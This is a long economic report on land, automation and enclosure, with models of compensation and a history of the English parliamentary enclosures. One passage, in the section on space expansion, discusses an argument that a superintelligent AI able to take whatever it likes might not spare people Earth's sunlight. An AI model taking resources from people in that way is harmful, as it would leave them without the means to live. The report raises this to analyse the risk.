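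At current food prices, an owner can lease out the plot, buy food and have £18,000 a year left over. If companies made similar offers for all farmland, a farmer would have to pay £20,000 a year for enough land to feed one person, and that person's food would cost at least as much. The owner's rent would then buy roughly the food that the plot used to grow. The owner could afford many more machine-made goods than before, but would eat no better. An owner who kept farming the plot would not have to buy food.

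Taxes can make that difficult. Suppose the authorities value the plot at £400,000, which is twenty years' rent, and tax it at 1 per cent a year. The owner would owe £4,000 a year on land that produces £2,000 worth of food a year. Even with perfect legal title, the owner might have to lease or sell the land because it had become valuable.

A tenant on the same plot has far fewer options. Even the entire crop would give the landlord only £2,000, a tenth of the company's offer. When the lease ends, the tenant has to leave and look for work, which pays £1,000 a year, half the price of a year's food. A benefit of £1,000 a year would cover the other half. If food rose to £20,000 a year and the wage stayed the same, the tenant would need a benefit of £19,000.

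Someone who farms the plot by custom usually doesn't receive the £20,000, because the company deals with the ministry that holds formal title to the land. Officials didn't have much reason to take an interest in the plot when it was worth £2,000 a year to the farmer, but they have more reason at £20,000 a year. If the ministry pays compensation for the lost crop, the farmer gets £2,000, which buys enough food only as long as food prices don't rise.

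As with the Newfoundland cod grounds, a village rule against selling plots would stop the company from buying them one at a time, but the ministry wouldn't have to follow it.

### Trading among themselves

If a baker, a farmer and a nurse lost all their outside customers to machines, they could still use their skills to work for one another. People have lived without an automated sector throughout history, and in principle they could go on doing so beside one.

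Outsiders would not need to agree to boycott the AI economy's products either. They could buy from it only what they could pay for, and if they have little to sell, they will mostly trade with one another whether or not they like it. Restrepo's no-AGI zone is a separate economy of this kind, and it has the same weakness, which is that the people in it need land.

On the figures above, each person living apart needs a plot that could be rented out for machines at £20,000 a year. A million such people would occupy land that could earn £20 billion a year in rent. They may have every right to do that, but every year somebody would point out how much rent was being lost.

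Outsiders also need things that they can't easily make. Most modern farmers buy fuel and fertiliser. If doing without fertiliser halved the harvest, each person would need twice as much land. Governments also want taxes in money, as they did from the hunters and gatherers in Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop's account.

Suppose a household needs £500 a year for fuel, £300 for fertiliser and £700 for tax. If outside work pays £5 an hour, the household has to do 300 hours of it a year to cover these bills. If the rate falls to 50p, it has to do 3,000 hours, which is much more than a full-time job. Automation might make fuel and fertiliser cheaper, or competition for energy might make them more expensive, but the tax bill stays the same until the government changes it.

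The household might do better by selling something that customers want from a human. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* gives the example of concerts, where having human performers is part of the product even if robots can play just as well. Handmade furniture and guided walks might sell for the same reason. Such sales could support some households, and perhaps whole villages near rich cities, but would help little in a remote farming district with nothing unusual to offer.

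Land is the one thing in such a district that the automated sector clearly wants. A family can sell a plot to pay for an operation or to help children who want to leave. Each sale may be sensible for the family, but it leaves the others with fewer neighbours to trade with. Korinek and Stiglitz expect people to be tempted to sell, because machines may be more patient than people and able to pay more. They suggest limiting such sales, which would create what they call a human "reservation".

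### What the Amish did when land became expensive

The Old Order Amish in the United States come closer to living apart than most people. They are a Christian group who restrict their use of modern technology, rely heavily on one another and educate their children mostly in their own schools. They own their farms under ordinary American law, which makes them much more secure than most customary users.

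Amish families are large, and parents have traditionally hoped to settle their children on farms of their own. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, the best-known Amish settlement, suburban building and the growth of the Amish population pushed up the price of farmland. Some families divided their farms or switched to products that earned more per acre. Many men took up carpentry, construction and other trades, often selling to non-Amish customers. Other families moved to where land was cheaper and started new settlements.

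These responses worked, and the Amish population has kept growing quickly. But the carpenters needed outside customers who would pay enough for human work, and the families that moved needed cheaper land elsewhere. In Korinek's model both conditions disappear, because wages fall everywhere and machines compete for land wherever they can use it. Amish furniture might still sell because people made it, so demand for the carpenters' work could last longer than the supply of cheaper land.

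The Amish have also needed tax concessions from the government. In 1961 federal tax officials seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who refused on religious grounds to pay social security tax. In 1965 Congress created an exemption for self-employed members of religious groups with such objections. Pennsylvania and many other states also let qualifying farmers pay property tax on what their land is worth for farming rather than on what a developer would pay for it. Without such a rule, the owner in the example above would owe twice what the plot produces.

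### More food, more energy, more space

Optimists reply that an economy productive enough to outbid farmers would also be good at saving land. Korinek and Stiglitz note that if land limited growth, inventors would have a strong incentive to find ways to use less of it. Suppose they could feed ten people from the plot. At a rent of £20,000, the land for each person's food would cost £2,000 a year, still twice what a person can earn. Harvests would have to rise at least twentyfold before a wage of £1,000 bought enough to eat. Greenhouses or factory-grown food might achieve that, but the company's offer for the land might rise in the meantime.

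Energy looks more promising, because people use well under 1 per cent of the energy that reaches the Earth from the Sun. Abundant energy would make fertiliser, desalinated water and indoor farming cheaper. But solar panels need space, and cheap open land is an obvious place to put them. People who rent pasture might lose it to solar farms that lower other people's electricity bills.

The most ambitious reply is that machines will expand into space, where energy and material are so plentiful that they will have no reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky wrote the sunlight essay to answer this. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 0.000000045 per cent of the sky, so a superintelligent AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that fraction of the energy. But the same fraction of a $170 billion fortune is about $77, and a billionaire with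 that fortune does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. An agent with vast resources could spare us and lose very little, but whether it does depends on its goals.

People also could not count on being able to pay for their sunlight. The AI would have to want something that people make and be unable to get it more cheaply elsewhere, perhaps by using the sunlight to make it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where the value of people's cooperation falls to zero once AI no longer depends on them, however many AIs there are to compete for it. If several AIs care about people a little, each would prefer that another paid for people's upkeep.

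Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect us, but it is about an AI that can take whatever it likes. A billionaire who won't give a stranger $77 usually doesn't steal $77 from one either, because courts and police deter theft. In an economy where the law still works, the argument shows only that outsiders can't count on keeping their land just because others could easily do without it, so they need a claim that someone will enforce.

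Reaching space on any useful scale would also take a long time, and companies would meanwhile use the land they already have access to. In Korinek's model, adding land increases the number of machines but doesn't raise wages. New territory would help outsiders if it left some land that nobody wanted for machines, or if outsiders owned part of it.

### Taxes and shares

Korinek and Stiglitz are more hopeful about taxes. Taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas taxing wages may lead people to work less. A government could therefore tax some of the rising rent and use it to compensate the people who lose, without reducing economic output. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also considers taxing land and energy, because companies would find it hard to move them abroad or replace them with AI. In practice, though, it can be difficult to separate the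 value of land from that of the buildings on it.

A tax of half the rent in the plot example would raise £10,000, enough to feed five people at the original price of food. But an owner who wanted to keep farming would owe £10,000 on a £2,000 harvest. A government that wants both to share the rent and to let people live apart has to exempt small farms, tax them on their farming value, or pay their owners enough to cover the bill. If food prices rise, it also has to raise the payments to match. Resource dividends, which give each resident a share of the income from a resource, raise the same difficulty.

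Such taxes might have to fall on AI systems themselves. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, argue that once autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources, taxing what people consume may no longer raise enough revenue. They compare taxing these systems to harvesting, because a government has to decide how much to take now and how much to leave to grow. The right balance depends on how willing people are to wait.

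People who own shares don't need to ask a government for money every year. But even if everybody held a share of the whole automated sector, some could still fall behind, as the British aristocracy did. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landed families owned much of the country's wealth and dominated Parliament, and the new industries badly needed capital. The families still lost their leading place, because much of the growth came from railways, factories and ironworks that other people built and owned.

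Ordinary investors could have the same trouble. An index fund buys shares in companies already on the stock market, but much of the growth may happen in new companies it can't invest in. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AI systems.

Suppose a fund starts out owning the entire economy, and half of all growth goes to new firms that it doesn't own. By the time the economy has doubled ten times, the fund's share is below 6 per cent. Its members are still about 58 times richer, and can buy 58 times as many goods whose prices haven't changed. But if land prices have risen as fast as the economy, about a thousandfold, the fund can buy only 6 per cent as much land as it could at the start. This won't matter to members who already own a house and a field, but those who rent will be competing with people who can offer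 their landlords more.

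## A model of enclosure, and what changes when the encloser hires nobody

A company that offers £20,000 a year for a plot expects to keep other people off it, which takes surveyors, fences, guards and lawyers. When land earns very little, these cost more than an owner could gain, so people tend to leave the land open.

Demsetz (1967) argued in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* that property rights emerge as a resource gains value. His example was the Montagnes, who hunted in the forests around Quebec. Before Europeans came to buy furs, the Montagnes hunted for food and for the few furs their families needed. Every beaver a hunter killed left fewer for the next hunter, but the loss was too small for anyone to do much about it. The fur trade made beavers valuable, and hunting increased. By the early eighteenth century, groups near Quebec were marking off hunting grounds by cutting their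 crests into the trees. On the south-western plains, no animal was worth as much and the herds wandered over huge distances, so the people there had little reason to draw boundaries.

One of the rules around Quebec let a starving hunter kill and eat someone else's beaver if he left the fur and the tail. The owner could keep others from taking the part that traders wanted, but anyone in need could still eat the rest, an exception that enclosers have rarely allowed.

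Demsetz explains when exclusive rights are likely to appear, but says much less about who will get them. The hunters around Quebec divided the forest among themselves. If an outsider had claimed it, the beavers might have been just as well protected and the hunters much worse off. Private rights also don't always make land more productive. Leeson and Harris (2018), in *Wealth Destroying Private Property Rights*, point to cases across the developing world in which privatising a commons destroyed wealth.

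### More output and lower pay

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that workers lose when someone else takes ownership of open land without compensating them, even if the land is then better managed. FAO's *The distributive impact of privatization* gives a simple version of the proof. People who share open land each take home the average output per person. An owner pays workers only what the last one hired adds to output, which is less than the average when land is crowded. The owner also hires fewer people than worked there before, so both jobs and pay fall.

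Cohen and Weitzman (1975) illustrate this with two villages and five workers. With *x* workers, the first village produces 12*x* − 2*x*² and the second produces 7*x* − *x*²/2. If people can settle where they like, three choose the first village and two the second, because everyone then gets 6 units. Total output is 30. But the third worker in the first village adds only 2 units there, and would add 4.5 in the second.

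Private owners would employ two people in the first village and three in the second, which would raise output by 8 per cent, to 32.5. The wage would settle at 4, so the owners would get 12.5 and the workers would get 20 between them, a third less than before.

Cohen and Weitzman prove that workers lose in every case of this kind, as long as each extra worker on a piece of land adds less than the one before. The original arrangement, which they call communal ownership, is really open access, because anyone may join a village and take an equal share. They also assume that enclosure does not improve farming methods. The result depends on who receives the rent. Everybody can gain if the former users become the owners, or get the money when the state sells the land. Weitzman wrote that people without property may have good reason to oppose such reforms "unless they get a specific kickback in one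 form or another".

### When it pays to enclose

Baker and Conning (2026), in *A Model of Enclosures*, drop the assumption about farming methods and add the cost of fencing. In their model, *L* people working on *T* hectares of open land produce

*A* × *T*¹⁻ᵅ × *L*ᵅ

where *A* is the general level of productivity and α, between 0 and 1, is labour's share of output on enclosed land. Enclosed land produces θ times as much as open land with the same number of workers. If better seed or drainage follows the fence, θ is above 1. Enclosing a hectare costs *c*. In the examples below α is 2/3, so doubling the number of people on a hectare raises its output by 59 per cent.

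People move between open and enclosed land until they earn the same on both. On open land they keep everything they produce, but on enclosed land they keep only the share α. Balancing the two gives the number of people on an enclosed hectare for each person on an open one:

Λ = (αθ)^(1/(1−α))

If θ is 1.2, Λ is about 0.5, so enclosed land employs half as many people per hectare as unenclosed land. If θ is 3, it employs eight times as many. The two kinds of land employ the same number per hectare when θ is 1/α, which is 1.5 here.

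The owner keeps the rest of the output as rent. If every hectare produced *Y* before any enclosure, and owners have now enclosed a share *t* of the land, the rent on an enclosed hectare is

*r*(*t*) = (1−α) × θ*Y* × [Λ / (1 + (Λ−1)*t*)]ᵅ

Enclosing another hectare pays if *r*(*t*) is greater than *c*. Because *t* is in the formula, each owner's decision affects everyone else's.

Suppose open land produces £900 a hectare and θ is 1.2. The first person to enclose a hectare would earn £230 in rent. As more people enclose land, they push workers onto the remaining open land, where output per person falls. Hired workers then have to accept lower wages, so rents rise. Once all the land is enclosed, the rent is £360 a hectare.

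If fencing costs £270 a hectare, the first person to enclose loses money, but somebody who expects everyone else to enclose can profit by doing the same. The village could therefore stay open or become completely enclosed. To decide between these outcomes, Baker and Conning suppose that each potential encloser treats every possible share of enclosed land as equally likely. The expected rent is then £283, so everybody encloses. Output rises to £1,080 a hectare, but £270 of that goes on fences. The remaining £810 is less than the £900 that the open land produced.

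If θ is above 1/α, tipping cannot happen. With θ at 3, the first encloser earns a rent of £3,600 a hectare, but enclosed land needs so many workers that wages rise as more land is enclosed. This lowers the rent to £900 a hectare by the time the last hectare is enclosed. If fencing costs £2,000 a hectare, people stop enclosing while some land is still open.

### Raid and trade

An encloser considers only the rent and the cost of the fence. Baker and Conning identify two other effects that a government trying to maximise total output would have to count. First, the people who were using the land lose what it contributed to their output. Ignoring this loss leads to too much enclosure. Second, enclosure can move people from crowded land to places where their work adds more, as when the third worker left Cohen and Weitzman's first village. The encloser has to pay these workers the full wage and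 so gains nothing from the improvement, which leads to too little enclosure.

The model uses two numbers to represent the rules that affect these gaps. The first, μ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a community regulates its land. When μ is 0, a household keeps its claim only by occupying the land. When μ is 1, the community recognises the claim of a household that is away, so people don't have to crowd onto the land to hold it. Mexican households became more likely to send somebody away to work once certificates meant they no longer had to occupy their land to keep it.

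The second number, τ, is the share of the open land's rent that an encloser has to pay the people who used it. With compensation included, enclosing pays if

rent on the enclosed hectare − τ × rent on an open hectare − *c* > 0

Baker and Conning take their names for the two extremes, "raid" and "trade", from a 1994 article by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney about relations between Native Americans and white settlers. τ is 0 in a raid, where the encloser pays nothing, and 1 in a trade, where the encloser pays in full. According to Anderson and McChesney, the United States government tended to negotiate treaties with tribes that could put up a serious fight, but after the Civil War, when the cavalry had weakened the tribes, it tended to take land by force.

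| Community regulation (μ) | Compensation (τ) | Amount of enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Too much in some places, too little in others |
| Full | None | Too much |
| None | Full | Too little |
| Full | Full | The amount that maximises output after fencing costs |

The second row shows that good management can make a commons more vulnerable to enclosure. When a community stops people from crowding its land, more of them look for paid work, which lowers wages and makes enclosure more profitable. If enclosers pay no compensation, they also take the value that the community's rules created. Making land cheaper to register can do similar damage where users have little protection, because it lowers *c* for whoever registers it first.

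Full regulation makes tipping less likely. Tipping can happen only when θ is below 1/α − μ(1−α)/α. With α at 2/3, this threshold falls from 1.5 with no regulation (μ = 0) to 1 with full regulation (μ = 1).

### What workers earn

If the land was open and enclosers pay no compensation, workers' total income, as a multiple of what it was before, is

(1 + (Λ−1)*t*)¹⁻ᵅ

After complete enclosure, workers' income is αθ times what it was before. In Weitzman's case, enclosure brings no improvement (θ = 1), and workers keep two-thirds of their old income. If θ is 1.2, they have 0.8 of it. If θ is 3, they have twice as much, even though they hand over a third of what they produce. Workers therefore gain only if θ is above 1.5, which is also the threshold between gradual enclosure and tipping.

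In a regulated commons, it also matters who benefited from the rules. If a chief charged villagers the full rent for using the land and kept the money, they were getting only two-thirds of the output before enclosure, so any improvement would leave them better off. If the chief shared the money among them, θ would still have to be above 1.5 for them to gain.

A single company with the right to enclose everything would consider its effect on wages. In the nineteenth century Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who promoted British colonies, wanted governments to price colonial land high enough that labourers could not quickly get farms of their own. Baker and Conning find that the single company would enclose everything in some places where small enclosers might not start, because enclosure pushes people into paid work. Where θ is high, it would sometimes enclose less than small enclosers do, because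 each new enclosed farm bids up wages.

Wakefield wanted settlers' labour. The medieval lords in Cohen and Weitzman's account wanted men who would fight for them and add to their standing, so an estate full of people was valuable even if it brought in little rent. A company that runs a mine or a solar farm entirely with machines has no use for the people on the land as workers or as followers.

### If enclosed land employs nobody

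Baker and Conning do not consider that case. The extension that follows is this report's own.

Suppose an automated company earns *R* a year from each hectare it encloses, after paying for its machines, and employs nobody. Everyone who used to live on that hectare moves to the land that is still open. The number of people stays the same, and they have only the share 1 − *t* of the original land. Output per person is then its old level multiplied by

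(1−*t*)¹⁻ᵅ

This is the earlier formula for workers' income with Λ set to zero. The table starts from the same open land, which produced £900 a hectare. A third of that, £300, was rent, meaning the land's contribution to output.

| Share of land enclosed | Output per person on open land | Rent on an open hectare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | £300 |
| Half | 79% | £476 |
| Nine-tenths | 46% | £1,392 |
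| 99% | 22% | £6,463 |

Output per person falls fairly slowly at first because people can work the remaining land harder. When half the land is enclosed, each open hectare has twice as many people on it and produces 59 per cent more.

The productivity of the enclosed land, θ, does not appear in the formula. In Baker and Conning's model, a high θ helps workers because enclosers compete to hire them. Here enclosers hire nobody, so no increase in θ, however large, raises what outsiders earn.

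### Paying for scarcer land

The right-hand column of the table is also what full compensation would cost. It rises because people on crowded land lose more when they have to give up another hectare. A company would go on enclosing land as long as

*R* − τ × (1−α)*Y*(1−*t*)⁻ᵅ − *c* > 0

Suppose fencing still costs £270 a hectare, and three companies could earn £400, £1,000 and £20,000 a hectare. If none of them has to pay compensation, all three will enclose whatever they can. The first company makes £130 a hectare by taking land that was worth £300 to its users, so the country loses £170 on the first hectare and more on each one after that.

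If the companies have to pay full compensation, the first won't enclose anything. The second will stop when about 74 per cent of the land is enclosed. The third can still pay £6,463 a hectare when 99 per cent is enclosed, and will stop only when about 0.2 per cent is left. Full compensation therefore protects land from uses that would barely make enclosure profitable, but a company with a very high return can afford to pay it.

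Outsiders could still end up richer if the payments rose with the value of land. Suppose companies have enclosed nine-tenths of it. If they pay £300 a year for every hectare, which is what the land was worth at the start, the outsiders' total income is 76 per cent of its old level. If they pay what each hectare was worth on the day they enclosed it, the payments exactly replace what outsiders have lost. If they raise all the payments each year to match the current rent, outsiders have 1.86 times their old income. A contract that fixes the price early could therefore leave outsiders poorer, even though it looks like a trade.

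The payments help only if there is food to buy, as with the owner who leased out a plot. When nine-tenths of the land is enclosed, the remaining tenth grows only 46 per cent as much food as the whole did, for the same number of people. The rest has to come from the machines or from other districts.

### Gradual or sudden

The tipping that Baker and Conning found depends on wages, because each enclosure lowers them and so makes the next more profitable. A company that employs nobody gains nothing from lower wages. If it pays no compensation, its profit per hectare is *R* − *c* however much land others have enclosed. If companies must pay compensation, each enclosure raises the price of the next hectare, which gives them a reason to slow down.

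Under the wage-driven model, a village might have stayed open as long as nobody expected a rush. When *R* is greater than *c*, the cost of fencing, the lack of an expected rush no longer protects it, because enclosing the first hectare pays whatever anyone expects the neighbours to do. The change could also be sudden for a different reason. If all the land is alike and *R* rises from just below *c* to just above it, the whole district becomes worth enclosing at once. In practice, though, companies would probably start with the flattest, sunniest or most mineral-rich sites.

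Tipping could also return if *c*, the cost of enclosure, falls. The first solar farm in a valley may have to pay for a road and a power line that later ones can share, so each project would make the next cheaper. Better fencing technology would lower the cost for everyone, as barbed wire did in the American West. Drones and cheap sensors might do the same for land now too large or remote to guard.

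### Which assumptions are doubtful

The assumption that enclosed land employs nobody is extreme, but relaxing it a little doesn't change much. If a mine employs a tenth as many people per hectare as the open land beside it, Λ is 0.1. With nine-tenths of the land enclosed, people then earn 57 per cent of what they used to, compared with 46 per cent if the mine employs nobody. They gain only if enclosed land employs more people per hectare than open land does. In a densely farmed district, even a mine that is a large employer by the standards of its industry could employ fewer people per hectare than the farms do.

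A more serious doubt is whether the owners would buy nothing from outsiders, as the extension assumes by definition. Suppose they pay people for music, care or handmade furniture. For incomes to return to their old level, the share of people who leave the land for such work has to equal the share of land enclosed, so if nine-tenths is enclosed, nine in ten people would have to find it. Paying them the old income would cost the owners £810 for every hectare in the district. If the owners earn £20,000 from each enclosed hectare, or £18,000 for every hectare in the district, they would have to spend only 4.5 per cent of their earnings.

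If rich owners like buying things from people, they could fully automate their land without making the people around it poorer. In Cohen and Weitzman's model, landlords spent rent on services, and workers still lost. But those rents came from land that was no more productive than before, and an automated sector could have much more to spend. However, the owners may live on another continent and buy services such as music there, and the displaced villagers would still need somebody to grow their food.

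The return *R* would also probably change as companies covered a region. As solar farms spread, for example, electricity would become cheaper and each new farm would earn less. Some land would therefore stay open even without compensation, though how much depends on how quickly the automated sector's own demand for power grows.

Other assumptions make the results too optimistic. A value of 2/3 for α means that people can get a good deal more from a hectare by working it harder. That may be reasonable for vegetables, but adding herders to a pasture doesn't make much more grass grow. If α were 1/3, output per person would fall to 63 per cent of its original level when half the land was enclosed, 22 per cent at nine-tenths and 5 per cent at 99 per cent. The model also leaves out depletion. People crowded onto a small pasture might overgraze it, and output would then fall year after year.

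The extension also treats all the remaining land as open access, so everybody who loses land can share it. A village with stints would probably not admit hundreds of strangers and their cattle. If such rules kept all newcomers out, enclosing half the land would leave half the people with everything they had before and the other half with nothing. Average income would be 50 per cent of its old level, compared with 79 per cent if they shared.

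Finally, the model treats τ as given, although it may change once companies no longer need workers. Farm labourers who lost their common could refuse to bring in the harvest, and a lord who wanted soldiers had some reason to keep his tenants' goodwill. People living around an automated mine can't strike, but they can still vote, sue, block the road or embarrass the project's shareholders, and their compensation will depend on how well those tactics work.

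## What the English enclosures gained and who lost

The English landowners who enclosed villages between 1750 and 1830 still needed people to work the land. They had to compensate those who could prove a right to it, but many people who used the land by custom had no proof. Writers have argued for about 250 years over how much enclosure increased the harvest and how much it took from the poor.

### Open fields, commons and waste

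Before enclosure, a typical Midland village had three large arable fields with no hedges inside them. A farmer's land lay in dozens of strips, most smaller than an acre, scattered across all three fields. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *Who had access to common land?*, explains that farmers grew crops on their own strips, but after the harvest anyone with common rights could graze animals on the stubble. Everyone had to finish harvesting before the animals came in. The manor court, a local court held in the lord's name, made by-laws to ensure this and to limit the number of animals.

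Villages also had common meadows, where people grazed animals once the owners had cut their hay, and a "waste" of heath, fen or moor that nobody ploughed. The lord of the manor owned the waste, but others had the right to graze animals there and sometimes to cut turf or gorse for fuel. Shaw-Taylor estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. Commons now make up about 3 per cent of England, and some survive because Victorian campaigners fought for them.

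Villagers may have kept their land in scattered strips as insurance, because heavy rain could ruin the crop on low-lying clay and spare the one on higher ground. Most historians used to think the strips were plainly inefficient, since farmers wasted time walking between them and suffered from their neighbours' neglect. But McCloskey (1972) pointed out in *The Enclosure of Open Fields* that villagers had centuries in which they could have swapped strips until each had a single block. McCloskey thought open fields had stopped being worthwhile by the eighteenth century but survived because getting rid of them was expensive.

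Landowners had long enclosed land by agreement, despite Tudor laws against enclosure. But to enclose a whole village at once, they needed the consent of everyone who owned a right in the land. In an example from McCloskey, with the arithmetic corrected, each owner has a 15 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. Ten owners would all agree only 20 per cent of the time, and twenty owners only 4 per cent. If the consent of four-fifths were enough, a village of either size would agree more than 80 per cent of the time.

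### Getting an enclosure through Parliament

From about 1750, landowners increasingly got round a refusal by asking Parliament for an act. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024), in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, describe the procedure:

1. The landowners who wanted enclosure hired a lawyer to draft a bill, held a public meeting and fixed their petition to the church door on three summer Sundays.
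2. They sent Parliament the petition and the draft, with a list of all the landowners that gave the value of each holding and whether its owner agreed, objected or was neutral.
3. A committee of members of Parliament (MPs), usually from the same county or a neighbouring one, checked the bill against Parliament's rules and heard objections. Both houses then voted. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed.
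4. The act named a surveyor, who mapped the land, and usually three commissioners, who held meetings where people could claim their rights.
5. The commissioners published an award, which ended the common rights, gave each recognised owner a compact plot and laid out new roads. People who disagreed could appeal to the courts.

At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the commissioners first met in June 1782 and made their award in August 1785.

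Parliament usually wanted the owners of three-quarters or four-fifths of the land, by value, to agree to an enclosure. McCloskey says an act of 1773 lowered the share from four-fifths to three-quarters, while Heldring and colleagues say there was no official figure until an act of 1836 specified two-thirds. They also note that Parliament approved some enclosures with less support than usual.

Consent was counted by the value of land owned, which gave large landowners most of the say. If three families owned 80 per cent of a village's land and forty smallholders owned the rest, the three could enclose it even if all forty objected. *From Unanimity to Proportionality* (2013) describes a 1751 protest against an enclosure bill for Staverton. The nineteen protesters said they owned a quarter of the field, had common rights over all of it and had not consented.

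### Whose rights counted

The commissioners gave plots to owners of strips in the open fields and to owners of cottages with common rights. They often compensated tithe owners too. Tithes, a tenth of farm output, had originally supported the Church but by then mostly went to private owners. At Barton-upon-Humber in Lincolnshire, three families who had pushed for enclosure, including the tithe owners, held 63 per cent of the parish afterwards.

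A family that rented a cottage with common rights got no plot, because the compensation went to its landlord. A family that had used the common without any recognised right usually got nothing either. In Gateward's Case in 1607, judges had ruled that people could not claim common rights merely because they lived in a village. The right had to belong to a house or a piece of land.

A farmer could point to a deed or an entry in the manor court's records as proof, but a widow who had gathered firewood for thirty years could show only that nobody had stopped her. Commissioners did interview local people about who used the common and for what, but Heldring and colleagues note that some rights were far easier to establish than others and some went uncompensated.

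The historian E. P. Thompson called enclosure "a plain enough case of class robbery". Most historians now think there was little corruption, and William Tate, who studied the records closely, found the commissioners scrupulous. But an honest commissioner could still leave a widow with nothing, because the law did not recognise what she had lost.

McCloskey argued that the rights of the poor were worth so little that fully compensating people like her would hardly have affected the landowners' profits. McCloskey was explaining why fairness probably didn't influence which villages enclosed, but the argument also means that landowners could have afforded to pay and mostly did not have to.

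Even people with good proof could lose their land, because they had to pay a share of the costs of enclosure. Heldring and colleagues cite an estimate of at least £12 an acre for lawyers, surveyors, roads and fences. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres would have owed £240, almost five times the farm's annual income. A square 4-acre plot also needs five times as much fence per acre as a square 100-acre farm. Wall (2026), in *Reconsidering women's role in enclosure protest*, reports that small farmers who could not afford the fencing often lost their land.

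### What labourers and women lost

How much the poor lost depends partly on how many of them had been using the commons. To find out, Shaw-Taylor identified who owned and rented the land and cottages that came with common rights. Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire had 53 such cottages in 1798, each with the right to graze two cows, a bullock and six sheep. Labourers made up 64 per cent of the men in the village but owned only 2 to 3 per cent of these cottages and were at most 18 per cent of the tenants. Farmers rented 69 per cent of the cottages, and some had several.

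Shaw-Taylor got similar results elsewhere in the south-east Midlands and concludes that 85 per cent of farm labourers had no access to common land by the end of the eighteenth century. If that is right, most labourers had no grazing to lose when Parliament enclosed their village. Some may have lost it earlier, though Shaw-Taylor has found no positive evidence that more of them once had common rights.

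This is strong evidence about legal grazing rights, but it leaves out people who had no legal right to use the common but whose neighbours let them. J. M. Neeson's *Commoners* (1993) is the best-known argument that enclosure did serious harm to ordinary villagers. Neeson emphasised the fuel, food and materials that villagers took from uncultivated common land, which made even landless families less dependent on wages. Jane Humphries argued in a 1990 article that women and children were often the main users of common rights, so losing those rights made the whole family more dependent on the husband's earnings.

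Protests against enclosure suggest that women had something to lose. Wall has collected about 150 enclosure riots between 1710 and 1830, mostly from newspapers, court records and state papers, whereas the standard database of over 3,000 English riots from the period includes only three. Women took part in 20 to 25 per cent of those Wall found, and more often where people were defending the right to gather. These figures are probably underestimates, because newspapers tended to mention women only if they were violent.

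A family with one cow was especially hard to compensate. In *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, Tan proposes that open fields made it easier to keep cows by reducing the number of bargains their owners had to make. A cow needs pasture for much of the year and occasionally a bull, and a household with one cow would struggle to provide either without its neighbours. An acre of private land might have been a fair exchange for the grazing right but still too small to keep the cow.

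Joyce Burnette's study of farm accounts found that women's day wages fell from 60 per cent of men's in the 1740s to 46 per cent in the late 1840s. *Greater Land Size but also Inequality?*, Duan's 2024 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, compares counties to see how much of this fall was due to enclosure. Dairy work declined in some areas, and large grain farms preferred to hire men for seasonal work. Duan finds that enclosure widened the pay gap overall, but only slightly, and concludes that other economic changes mattered more. In some northern counties, enclosure may have increased demand for women's work after the wars with France.

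Duan's result is compatible with Humphries, because a woman who had sold eggs and butter from animals on the common could lose all of that income while her daily wage stayed the same.

### How much more the land produced

Rents rose sharply when villages enclosed, often doubling. This could have happened because enclosed land produced more or because landlords took a larger share of what it already produced. Nearly every enclosure act cancelled the existing leases, which gave landlords a good opportunity to increase their share.

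Allen (1982), in *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures*, tried to tell these explanations apart using figures for 231 farms. The agricultural writer Arthur Young, who strongly supported enclosure, had collected them on tours of England in the late 1760s. For each farm, Allen calculated the surplus, which was the revenue left after subtracting all costs except land. Those costs included a wage for the farmer's family.

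| Per acre | Surplus | Rent | Tithes and taxes | Left for the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open farms | £2.16 | £0.73 | £0.21 | £1.22 |
| Enclosed farms | £1.00 | £0.65 | £0.12 | £0.24 |

Farmers in open fields paid far less rent than the land was worth to them, so landlords could have more than doubled the rent even if farming had not improved. On enclosed farms, most of the surplus went to rent and taxes.

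The open farms look more productive partly because their acreage excludes the commons where their animals grazed. When Allen adjusted for common rights, rainfall and warmth, the difference in efficiency was no longer statistically significant. Wheat yields were also slightly higher on the open farms, at 24.5 bushels an acre compared with 22.5 on the enclosed farms. Allen concluded that enclosure mainly moved income from farmers to landowners. He compared it to modern land reforms that governments justify as efficient but that mostly redistribute wealth, in enclosure's case to people who were already rich.

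The same figures are evidence against Hardin's account, in which herders overgraze shared pasture until it is ruined. Farmers would pay about 6 shillings more a year for an acre that came with the right to graze one sheep on the common. That right would have been worth nothing if overgrazing had ruined the commons.

Allen's sample includes only 27 fully open farms, and none on the heaviest clays, where enclosure might have helped farmers install drains or switch to pasture. It compares different villages at one time rather than following any village through enclosure. The average open farm had 247 acres, so the farmers who lost income in these figures were not poor.

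Heldring and colleagues found a much larger increase in output. They used surveys from the 1830s that recorded wheat yields and the value of individual plots in a sample of about 3,600 parishes. Parliament had enclosed 1,163 of these. In a simple comparison, yields in those parishes were only about 4 per cent higher than in the rest. But many of the other parishes had already enclosed much of their land by agreement, so they may have had most of the benefit too.

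To deal with this, they looked for something that affected a parish's chance of getting an act but had no other effect on its harvests, and chose the strictness of the MPs. They measured this for each parish by the share of enclosure petitions from the 350 nearest parishes that had succeeded. For Meldreth in Cambridgeshire, those parishes include some in Hertfordshire, and a Hertfordshire MP sat on the committee for Meldreth's petition in 1813. A parish was more likely to get an act if more of the petitions from nearby parishes had succeeded, even after allowing for its soil, height and location.

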